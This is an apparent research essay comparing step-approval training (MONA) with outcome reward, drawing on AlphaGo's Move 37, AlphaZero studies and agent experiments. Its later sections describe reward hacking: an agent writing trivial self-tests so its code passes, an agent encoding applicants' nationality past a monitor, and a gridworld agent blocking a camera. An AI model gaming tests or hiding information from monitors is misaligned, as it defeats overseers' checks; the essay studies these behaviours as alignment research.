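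Ratings of long-term value therefore have an advantage over training that only counts disagreements with an expert. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner driving near a cliff. If it drives off, the expert's advice from then on is to keep going straight, which is very easy to copy. So training that treats all disagreements equally may teach the learner to drive off the cliff immediately. Even a crude estimate of how bad the fall is would prevent this.

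The bound is of little help with the cautious rater, because ε is the largest error anywhere. The sacrifice has a true value of 10 and a rating of 1, so ε is 9. The bound then allows a loss of up to 36 over two steps, although the entire game is worth 10 and the actual loss is 5. One large error is enough to make the guarantee useless, even if the rater is accurate to two decimal places in a million other situations.

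Repeated rounds of rating have an even weaker guarantee. The rater only has to estimate what the current agent will achieve, which may be easier than estimating optimal play, but a mistake in one round can make the policy worse, and the next round starts from that worse policy. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates the usual long-run bound, 2γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the error in rating the current policy. With γ = 0.95, this is 760ε. Repeated rating can take an agent beyond the rater's own plans, as it does in the tree, but the bound guarantees almost nothing if the ratings are even slightly wrong.

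### Looking a few steps ahead

Instead of asking the rater for more accuracy, a developer can ask for less foresight. The agent learns from the real rewards of the next *k* steps and uses the rater's estimate only for what comes after them. It maximises

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + γᵏ × the rater's estimate of the situation after *k* steps.

This is ordinary step approval when *k* = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when *k* covers the whole episode. Sun and colleagues analysed the cases in between. They built a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead, using values that are off by ε, loses on the order of γε/(1 − γ). Looking *k* steps ahead reduces the bound to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ε falls from 19 for one step to 3.4 for five steps and 1.5 for ten.

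In the tree, a two-step horizon is enough to overcome the rater's pessimism, because the sacrifice and the follow-up earn a total reward of 10 before the agent needs the rater's estimate. But the agent finds this sequence only because the reward for the follow-up is also credited to the sacrifice. The same mechanism rewards any two-step reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues discuss such intermediate horizons as a way of trading safety for performance, and in a small gridworld they could compensate for noisier ratings by lengthening the horizon.

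More lookahead can make an agent do worse. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimises one step ahead happens to choose the best path, for a total of 91, while an agent that optimises two steps ahead takes another path and ends with −91. An agent that only imagines the next *k* steps also needs a model of how the world responds. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the analysis to imperfect models, whose errors add to the loss.

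Cheng and colleagues blend the two sources more gradually, using a number λ between 0 and 1. They add (1 − λ)γ times the estimated value of the next situation to each reward and shrink the discount factor from γ to λγ. The agent relies entirely on the estimates at λ = 0 and learns entirely from rewards at λ = 1. They split the agent's total shortfall into a bias from trusting imperfect estimates and a regret from not learning the modified task perfectly. A small λ makes the task easier to learn from limited experience but increases the bias if the estimates are poor.

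Their analysis also shows which mistakes matter. Raising or lowering all the estimates by the same amount changes nothing. Pessimism is also fairly harmless if the estimates are "improvable", meaning that in every situation some action's reward plus the estimate for what follows is at least as high as the estimate for the present situation. The true values of any policy, including the cautious rater's, meet this condition. With such estimates, the bias depends only on how far they undervalue the situations along the best path. Underrating a hundred bad positions does no damage, but underrating the position after the sacrifice makes the agent miss the game's best line. An optimistic rater can do harm in more places, by drawing the agent to positions that are worse than their ratings.

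Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, starting with a low λ and raising it as the agent gained experience. The agent usually learned considerably faster than with the same algorithm and no value estimates, although the gain was small for one robot, and another may have settled on a worse solution. For one hopping robot, performance fell when they set λ above 0.98, so relying partly on rough estimates worked better than relying almost entirely on real rewards. Most of these estimates came from the recorded results of earlier policies, so the experiments support using imperfect foresight to help an agent learn from outcomes, but they don't test whether human foresight can replace those outcomes.

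### Random errors and shared blind spots

An error bound doesn't distinguish between errors of the same size, but some are much easier to remove than others. Random errors matter because the agent picks the highest-scored action, which tends to be one the rater has overrated. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally poor, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-rated action will look about 0.32 better than it is. If 100 raters score each action independently and the developer averages their scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the overestimate to about 0.03.

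A majority vote can also be more accurate than a single rater if most raters tend to be right. When each of 25 independent raters has a 70% chance of picking the better of two actions, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. But in a position where most people make the same mistake, and each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

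Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, measured how much a learner can gain when the errors are mostly random. They trained small language models to continue written records of human chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated at most 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. In the idealised setting they analyse, a model that plays each move as often as its teachers did cannot beat the best of them, because it also reproduces their blunders. Choosing the most likely move works like a vote, in which one player's blunder loses to the sensible move that most others would have made. The benefit came largely from a small number of positions.

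The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 model's training games were indeed less varied. Zhang and colleagues also state that their result is no evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". These models learned from moves rather than ratings, but a vote among raters can also cancel out random mistakes, though not mistakes the raters share.

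Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner can outdo a group of experts who each understand different situations, if the experts choose at random in the situations they don't understand. The few who know the answer then decide the vote. Suppose ten raters score the sacrifice, and only one sees the follow-up and gives it 10. If the other nine guess at random between 0 and 10, the average is about 5.5, just enough to beat quiet. If the other nine all expect to retreat and give it 1, the average is 1.9, and the agent plays quiet. Adding more raters like those nine only brings the average closer to 1.

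## How well do experts judge superhuman moves in Go and chess?

Professional Go players could make this kind of shared mistake because they had studied the same games and learned the same proverbs. In March 2016, AlphaGo began to play moves that went against those proverbs. The commentators at its match with Lee Sedol judged each move as a rater would, before anyone could see where it led, although nobody was training AlphaGo on their opinions.

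### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. They count lines from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge, and players normally use it against stones on the third line. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit against a white stone on the fourth line. Players would usually consider this a bad trade, because it let White take an extra line of territory along the side.

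The computer scientist Ken Regan, who was watching live, recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that the commentator Michael Redmond, who held the highest professional rank of 9-dan, thought the move was a transmission error. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had seen comments that Gu Li, a Chinese world champion, and other professionals laughed at a move and called it worthy of a fourth- or fifth-dan, but the poster wasn't sure it was this one. A commenter on *What was so great about move 37* remembers the commentators first calling the move a "misclick", then failing to understand it, then saying such moves were known to be bad, and finally being surprised that it had worked.

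It is hard to find a professional who saw the point of the move immediately. Another poster in the thread thought that Takemiya, famous for building in the centre, would have approved, since he had made similar trades. Fan Hui, the European champion, reportedly called the move beautiful that day, but he had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had spent months playing against it since. Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, praised the "creative" shoulder hit within hours in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), but by then he knew the result and had consulted three commentaries.

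AlphaGo's developers later reported that the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. This number comes from the policy network, which narrows down the moves to consider. A separate value network predicts how likely a position is to lead to a win, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains. The developers had first trained the policy network to predict the moves in records of human games, so the number estimates what people would play and is only weak evidence of how they would rate the same move if someone else played it. A move can be rare because people consider it and reject it, or because they overlook it, in which case they may admire it as soon as they see it. The commentators' reactions are better evidence of how people rate this move, and they suggest that people reject it.

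A rater who shared Redmond's first impression would have scored the move below the ordinary alternatives, and an agent trained on step approval would have learned not to play it. The same problem would probably have arisen earlier, at move 15. Kierulf points out that this was a forcing move that professionals usually save for much later in the game and never play without first extending along the bottom. In his account, the shoulder hit at move 37 made it work. A rater who couldn't foresee move 37 would therefore have marked down move 15 as well.

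Opinion then changed quickly. Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, and once the commentators had recovered, they used words like "beautiful" (Bailey, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, 2017). Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo quotes Lee as saying the move convinced him that the program was creative. By September, Gu Li had joined Fan and another 9-dan, Zhou Ruiyang, in an "exhaustive analysis" of the match that drew on AlphaGo's own assessments (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*, 2016).

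AlphaGo's victory must explain some of this change of opinion, but winning a game doesn't show that any particular move in it was good. A better check came from KataGo, a later, independent Go engine. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

### Who is winning?

A rater who scores a move by its expected value also has to judge positions, and the professionals had trouble with this too. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that towards the end of the first game, Redmond still thought it "very close", while Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was shaking his head because he knew AlphaGo was winning. Lee then resigned. According to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis said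 after the second game that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had been high from about halfway, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. AlphaGo won both games, though two games are a small sample.

Experts could also rate a move too highly. Lee won the fourth game after wedging a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78, which Redmond called "really brilliant" (quoted in Hassabis, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016). *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that a day later, after going through the game carefully, he was convinced that the move didn't work. AlphaGo had answered it badly, and the developers looked for a bug but found none, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Both of Redmond's verdicts can be right, because a move's value depends on who plays the rest of the game, and this one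 won against that version of AlphaGo but would not have won against correct defence.

In the fifth game, AlphaGo played an early move that looked like a mistake. In his account of the day, Hassabis added that it "could have been a creative and effective new move". Three games after Move 37, observers could no longer tell much about whether a move was good or bad from how strange it looked. A rater in this position may decide to trust the agent, but will then approve its mistakes as well as its discoveries.

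### Openings that teachers called mistakes

Teachers had disparaged some of AlphaGo's openings for generations, so they had far longer to judge them than a commentator, who has a minute or two to react. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone in the opponent's corner, on the point three lines from each edge. The invasion takes the corner's territory immediately, but textbooks described it as unsuitable for the opening because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last few exchanges of that sequence, so it kept most of the territory and gave the opponent only moderate influence.

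The textbooks were right about the sequence they taught, but their assessment of the first move relied on the mistaken assumption that everyone would continue in the usual way. The cautious rater makes the same mistake in expecting to retreat after the sacrifice. An agent might have persuaded a rater to approve the invasion by explaining which exchanges it meant to skip. If it had proposed only the first stone, the rater would have given it the low score that the textbooks implied.

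AlphaGo also went against the Go proverb that on the second line "there is only defeat". In one game it played six stones there for four points of territory, to keep White's groups apart, and went on to secure a winning advantage. Baker and Fan think most players would have rejected the exchange instantly.

Professionals adopted some of the new ideas quickly. By April 2017, at least one had tried the early invasion, which is now standard, in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had also won a tournament game by then with AlphaGo's variation of another opening. In a later game review for the American Go E-Journal, Redmond observed that opening techniques used by AlphaGo Zero, a successor that often played on 3-3 points, had become popular among some young professionals.

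This suggests that the approval ceiling can be raised, because raters who had learned the new openings could have taught them to another agent through approval alone. But the raters learned those openings from a program that had learned from won and lost games, so their better judgement came partly from outcome reward.

### Seventy years of professional moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professional Go play had changed between 1950 and 2021. The researchers scored more than 5.8 million decisions from the first 60 moves of professional games. For each decision, the Go engine KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play, and the researchers compared the winning chances after the human's move with those after KataGo's choice.

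The quality of professional Go play hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The long plateau is surprising because every game has a winner, so professionals had been learning from outcomes all along. But if everyone believes a move is bad, hardly anyone plays it, and there are too few results to correct the belief. Programs that play against themselves can try moves that a professional would be embarrassed to play.

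Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their data. Before 2016, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points, and players made their first novel move earlier in the game.

Memorising engine moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the human decisions differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. Players also got better at answering opponents who had just departed from the engine's line. They seem to have learned something about judging positions in addition to memorising moves, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

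These scores measure what players chose, so they are only indirect evidence of how well players rate moves. A professional who plays an inferior move either overlooked the better one or considered it and rated it too low, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two. A move that differs from the engine's choice also isn't always a mistake, since several moves may be about equally good. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the AI's choice just over 37% of the time.

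The best players have studied with engines every day for a decade and still don't understand all of the engines' moves. *Article*, a forum post by towforce (2026), quotes a report by the journalist Michelle Kim that names Shin among the top players who don't understand them all. One professional told Kim that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

A rater who misses a single brilliant move may do little harm, because there is usually a decent alternative. AlphaGo could well have won the second game without Move 37. But small losses add up over a game. Losing half a percentage point of winning chances on each of 100 moves turns an even game into a certain loss.

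### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explained a chess engine's moves to experts. The engine, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal workings for concepts that guide its plans, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that contained something absent from human games. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept.

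Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position without help. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations. In the last, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The paper gives percentages without naming the players, and these correspond to the following scores.

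| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

Every grandmaster improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no comparison group, so the new puzzles may have been easier. The low starting score is not surprising, because Schut and colleagues chose complex positions where AlphaZero's ideas were likely to be unfamiliar.

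The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of how they would have done as raters. Once they had seen AlphaZero's calculations, they often approved of its moves. One grandmaster had developed a bishop to its natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's position. He called this "clever" and explained why the natural move gave Black a useful option. Another called one solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". This supports Farquhar and colleagues' expectation that judging a plan is easier than devising it, at least when the agent shows its reasoning.

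But the grandmasters knew the moves were AlphaZero's, and nobody asked them to tell these apart from tempting bad ones. In the last phase, when they had to choose moves themselves, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. They had found the move but rated another one higher, even after instruction.

In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero passed up a chance to recover material and instead advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered the advance but rejected it because Black could defend the extra material with a rook. In the line AlphaZero calculated, the rook made that move but was badly placed, and White pushed the pawn twice more to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster saw the first move and the reply but missed the strength of the follow-up, so a score based on that judgment would have steered an agent away from the best move.

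### Rating a move that someone else found

None of this measures how accurately experts rate moves they are given. To measure that, researchers would have to mix an engine's best moves with plausible inferior ones and have strong players score them all without knowing which were which, once with the engine's supporting lines and once without. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much explanation helps.

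Published commentaries on famous games are a fairly close test of how well experts judge moves. The annotators had the moves in front of them, plenty of time and knowledge of the result. Even so, chess programs have since found many errors in the classic commentaries, as Regan notes in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*.

With enough time, experts can approve some moves that they would never have played and that look wrong at first. Go players use a technique called tewari, in which they replay the same stones in a different order. If sensible moves could also have led to the same position, the odd move probably did no harm. Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, applies this kind of analysis to games AlphaGo played against itself. He also asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about an odd early exchange, and they told him that it was unusual but lost nothing. They may well have been right, and they did not need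 to explain how AlphaGo found the exchange to judge it.

### Where the right answer is known

So far the correct answers have come from a stronger engine. For chess endings with few pieces, a tablebase gives them exactly. It is built by working backwards from every checkmate and labelling each position as a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. The proof of Theorem C.3 uses the same reasoning.

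Tablebases have shown that some old expert judgments about chess endgames were wrong. Endgame manuals treated two bishops against a knight as generally drawn, largely because of a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the ending and found that the side with the bishops nearly always wins, though it can take 66 moves. A rater who trusted the manuals would have scored any trade into this ending as giving up the win.

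Even a correct verdict on a position may not be enough to guide play. Every grandmaster knows that queen against rook is normally a win. But when Walter Browne took the queen against Thompson's database in the late 1970s, he failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allowed, because the database defended in ways that no human would. Browne knew the position was won but couldn't tell which moves made progress. An agent could have the same problem if its rater gives full marks to every move that keeps the win, because it could move its queen back and forth with perfect scores until the 50 moves were nearly up. To prevent this, the rater would also have to judge how far away the win is.

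No tablebase can cover full-sized Go. KataGo Books cautions that its engine analysis isn't a rigorous solution even for a 7-by-7 board. It also credits an early paper on 7-by-7 Go, written with help from professionals, with finding the right moves well before anyone else, though later researchers may not have known about it.

### When the strange move is wrong

Engines make mistakes that people can see. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. The program was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat a top KataGo-based program without computer help.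 Schut and colleagues mention that AlphaZero-style programs may have similar weaknesses in chess.

In these games, an ordinary human rater would have scored the endangered ring more accurately than the engine did. Experts may therefore be worth consulting even about an engine that nearly always beats them. Because engines can have such weaknesses, an expert who disagrees with one isn't necessarily wrong. However, the circular trap is too rare in professional games to cast much doubt on the trend that Shin and colleagues found.

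Still, the evidence from Go and chess mostly favours outcome reward, and it supports the concession by Farquhar and colleagues that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. MONA permits ratings that take a lot of time and effort, and a rater with six months to study the match, as Gu Li, Zhou Ruiyang and Fan had, might have approved the shoulder hit. But no developer could spend months on every move of the thousands of practice games that AlphaGo needed to become so strong. The three analysts could also consult AlphaGo's own evaluations, which the program had learned from the results of games.

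Farquhar and colleagues think the lesson of Move 37 is limited because Go has a perfectly specified reward. The rules determine who has won, so a baffling move that improves the chances of winning is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation where the score no longer measures what the designer wanted. They doubt that people can generally tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask. If AlphaGo had been winning because of a fault in the scoring software, Redmond could have been just as puzzled by Move 37, and the later enthusiasm for it would have been a mistake.

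## How do agents trained on step approval alone perform?

Researchers can tell whether an agent has made a real discovery or exploited a scoring fault if they build in the fault themselves and keep a correct measure that the agent never trains on. Farquhar and colleagues did this in three small tasks, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA. Ordinary training passed later scores back to earlier steps. MONA split each episode into single steps before updating the policy, so an action's score affected only that action. Both methods used the same scores, so any difference between the agents comes from this split and not from better information.

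### Writing tests, then code

In the coding task, the agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets a short programming problem, such as sorting a list. It first writes ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then writes the program. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character to discourage long code. Farquhar and colleagues reserved a separate set of ten to twenty sound tests per problem for measuring the result.

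The ordinary agent learned to make the second step easy. After about 500 rounds of training, it answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output. Its program then returned the input unchanged. All ten tests were correct, and the rating did not require variety. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the agent switched to programs that return a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the held-out tests.

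The MONA agent wrote broad tests, probably because the model already had that habit. The approval rating ignored coverage, so it neither taught the agent to write broad tests nor gave it a reason to narrow them. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the MONA agent tested single letters, blank strings and whole sentences, while the ordinary agent at the same stage of training tested single words and an empty string. If the model had started out writing narrow tests, this approval would not have corrected it.

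In the coding task, much of what MONA taught the agent may have been to stop following an instruction to fail. Gemini had already been trained extensively on similar problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This lowered its starting performance and left room for training to help. Without that instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to write trivial tests, while the MONA agent learned nothing new.

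### Loan decisions

The loan task gives an agent a reason to use information it is supposed to ignore. The same model summarises an invented loan application and then accepts or rejects the applicant, seeing only its own summary. A monitor deducts points from the summary for any reference to nationality. The decision earns 1 point if it matches the label in the data and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

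Farquhar and colleagues labeled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. They made every applicant whose final label was "accept" Welsh and the rest English. Cash flow therefore matches the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always does. An agent that judges by cash flow alone averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while an agent that knows the nationality can average 1.

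Over five seeds, the MONA agent reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, because it had learned to pass nationality on to the decision step without triggering the monitor. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in each application, which sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected the MONA agent's.

In this task a score of 0.4 is a success, because the designers don't want nationality to count. But myopic training treats a legitimate clue that the rater forgot the same way as a forbidden one. Suppose the perfect clue had been a record of late payments, which the model tended to leave out of its summaries and the rater never asked for. MONA would not have rewarded the agent for including it, and the agent would have missed the same 0.6 points.

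### How much foresight did these tasks need?

Both tasks end at the second step, so the score for that step is an outcome, at least as the designers measured it. One task scores whether the program passes the tests, and the other scores whether the decision matches the label. MONA agents therefore learned the second step from real results, just as ordinary agents did. Approval replaced the outcome only at the first step, where it had very little effect.

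In the loan task, the average deduction for mentioning nationality was below 0.002 out of 1 for both agents, so the score varied too little to teach them much. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the deduction's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the ordinary agent behaved much as before. When they gave the MONA agent's summaries to a copy of the model that had no training on the task, the copy earned about half as much as the MONA agent. A large part of the MONA agent's skill therefore lay in the decision step, which it had learned from outcomes.

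The researchers also chose tasks where they expected ordinary training to go wrong. In another task, a series of auctions between two agents, they expected it to produce collusion. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of sharing their price limits but always went back to bidding honestly up to the limit, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the learning set-up and moved the inconclusive result to an appendix. Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for demonstrating a defence, but it means that MONA's wins over ordinary training are little evidence of how much performance it loses when the reward is sound. Measuring that loss would take a long task with a trustworthy reward, such as a game, in which a MONA agent and an ordinarily trained agent could both train until they stopped improving.

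### The camera and the boxes

The third task, Camera Dropbox, lasts up to 50 steps. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row watches the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends as soon as the camera sees a box go in, so an honest agent scores once. An agent can also block the camera's view with one box and then get both boxes into the hole.

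To produce the approval scores, Farquhar and colleagues wrote down a correct reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. They computed the best policy for that reward and used the value of every position under that policy as the scores. With these scores, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped, while an agent with a long horizon blocked the camera. The researchers found the same difference in neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaging ten runs of each kind. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop doing so in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. So MONA can remove a bad strategy as well as keep an agent from finding one.

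The gridworld is an easy test for raters, though, because the approval comes from someone who has already solved the game, which is the case that Theorem C.3 covers. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from such scores in practice, but it does not show that a person could supply them.

### Lengthening the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues also tried gridworld horizons between MONA's single step and ordinary training's whole episode, using approval only to account for what came after the horizon. With exact approval, a one-step horizon was enough to solve the task, and longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. The researchers then imitated a less reliable rater by adding random noise to the approval values. The noisier the approval, the more often the one-step agent failed to get any box into the hole.

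The one-step agent is so sensitive to noise because good and bad moves usually differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in value. Unless a move traps a box, it mainly shortens or lengthens the route by a step or two. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the better of two moves that are 0.02 apart gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. An agent with a longer horizon can take into account the full point for getting a box into the hole, which is far larger than the noise.

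Even with heavy noise, the researchers found horizons long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. Such horizons exist in this game because the honest solution takes fewer steps than blocking the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the range of safe horizons grew. A developer with a real task would not know how many steps the shortest reward hack takes, and that hack might take fewer steps than the honest solution.

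Very noisy approval can be worse than none. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent whose approval had noise of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. The noise was random, so the experiment did not test consistent mistakes, such as the cautious rater's misjudgment of the sacrifice.

### A rater that has to learn

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath replaced the known values with a learned rater. The rater has two simple statistical models trained on sampled episodes. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to an episode with the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to an episode with hacking. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities. Heath compared his best run with Google DeepMind's released results for ordinary training and for MONA with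 exact approval.

| Training | Steps of practice | Blocks the camera | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | about 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned rater | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The agent with the learned rater had about 650 times less practice than the others. If its episodes ran to the limit of 50 steps, it played only about 30 of them. So little practice could account for most or all of the drop from 99.9% to 11.9%. The agent's average return of −0.363 fits this explanation. If each failed episode lost the full 0.5 points, the successful ones took about 35 steps on average. That is a long time to push a box across a tiny grid, so the agent may have succeeded mostly by wandering.

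The learned rater may also explain the poor result. Heath acknowledges that his statistical models are simple and may have given the agent too little guidance to learn either the intended behaviour or the hack. Some of his runs lasted 3,072 steps, and none with a learned rater beat the one in the table. But most settings had only one run, and 3,072 steps is still very little training. To separate the two explanations, he would need to train an agent with exact approval for the same 1,536 steps, or one with the learned rater for a million. Heath notes that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack", so the absence of hacking is equally hard to interpret.

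### Step scores in longer tasks

By 2026, researchers were training language-model agents on much longer tasks with a score for each step, but they usually kept outcome reward as well. *TRCA* (2026) scores steps against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and combines these scores with the final result. It adds step scores because a weak model may succeed too rarely to learn much from outcomes alone. People seldom supply the step scores. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes nearly all the methods it covers in this area as attempts to get a signal at every step without human labels.

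*Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents that search the web and write up what they find, and it scores each research turn by the evidence the turn adds. Training the research turns on these scores alone, without the outcome, lowered the average over three benchmarks by a modest 2.3 points. However, the scorer could see what each search had found, so it had less to predict than a rater who judges a search before the agent runs it.

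Step scores can also beat outcome reward. In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time* (2026), a drawing agent trained on the quality of the canvas after each part did better than one trained on the quality of the finished picture. A half-finished sketch can be compared with what it should look like at that stage, so scoring it took little foresight. The merit of the sacrifice in the tree, by contrast, isn't visible until the follow-up.

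Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to replacing reward from outcomes completely. They broke expert solutions into steps, showed a model the expert's work up to some point, and asked it for the next step. They rewarded the model for how closely its step matched the expert's, calculated as twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of both steps. The model could reason freely beforehand, because only the step was scored. Training did not check the final answer or use later scores to reward earlier steps.

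Trained on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters learned considerably more from this method than from outcome reward. The model rarely found a correct answer, so outcome reward gave it little to learn from. The method also helped with software-engineering tasks. The best mathematics results came from training on similarity first and outcomes afterwards.

Outcomes also shaped the similarity scores, because Deng and colleagues took their mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that had learned from the correctness of final answers. Their rater also did not predict where an unfamiliar step might lead, so a step that was better than the expert's but looked different would get a low score. This reward therefore has much the same limit as imitation.

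### A rater that misses the necessary step

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested scores that do require foresight. Their agent, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, did household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld and bought products in a simulated shop called WebShop. Episodes lasted up to 30 actions in the house and 15 in the shop. The rater was JEV, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1. In the foresight versions, JEV saw the episode only up to the action it was scoring. The researchers added its scores to the outcome reward.

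| Training signal | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With foresight: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| With foresight: did this action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| With the whole episode visible: did this action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Foresight was useful here, even from a rater that completed only 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself. The size of the gain is less certain, because the outcome-only results come from an earlier paper. Testing each trained agent three times also doesn't show how much the results would vary if it were trained again.

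The gains from foresight were uneven. On chores with two objects that the agent could put away in either order, the success rate rose from 53.5% to more than 72%. On chores that required the agent to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away, the change ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 16, depending on the chore and the question.

JEV often misjudged the order of the steps. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent had reached the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. When choosing the next action, JEV gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the missing step. When the researchers removed the destination from the goal, leaving only a task such as heating the mug, the probability of the necessary actions rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the actions needed for the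 missing step, but it favoured the part of the full task that it could finish immediately.

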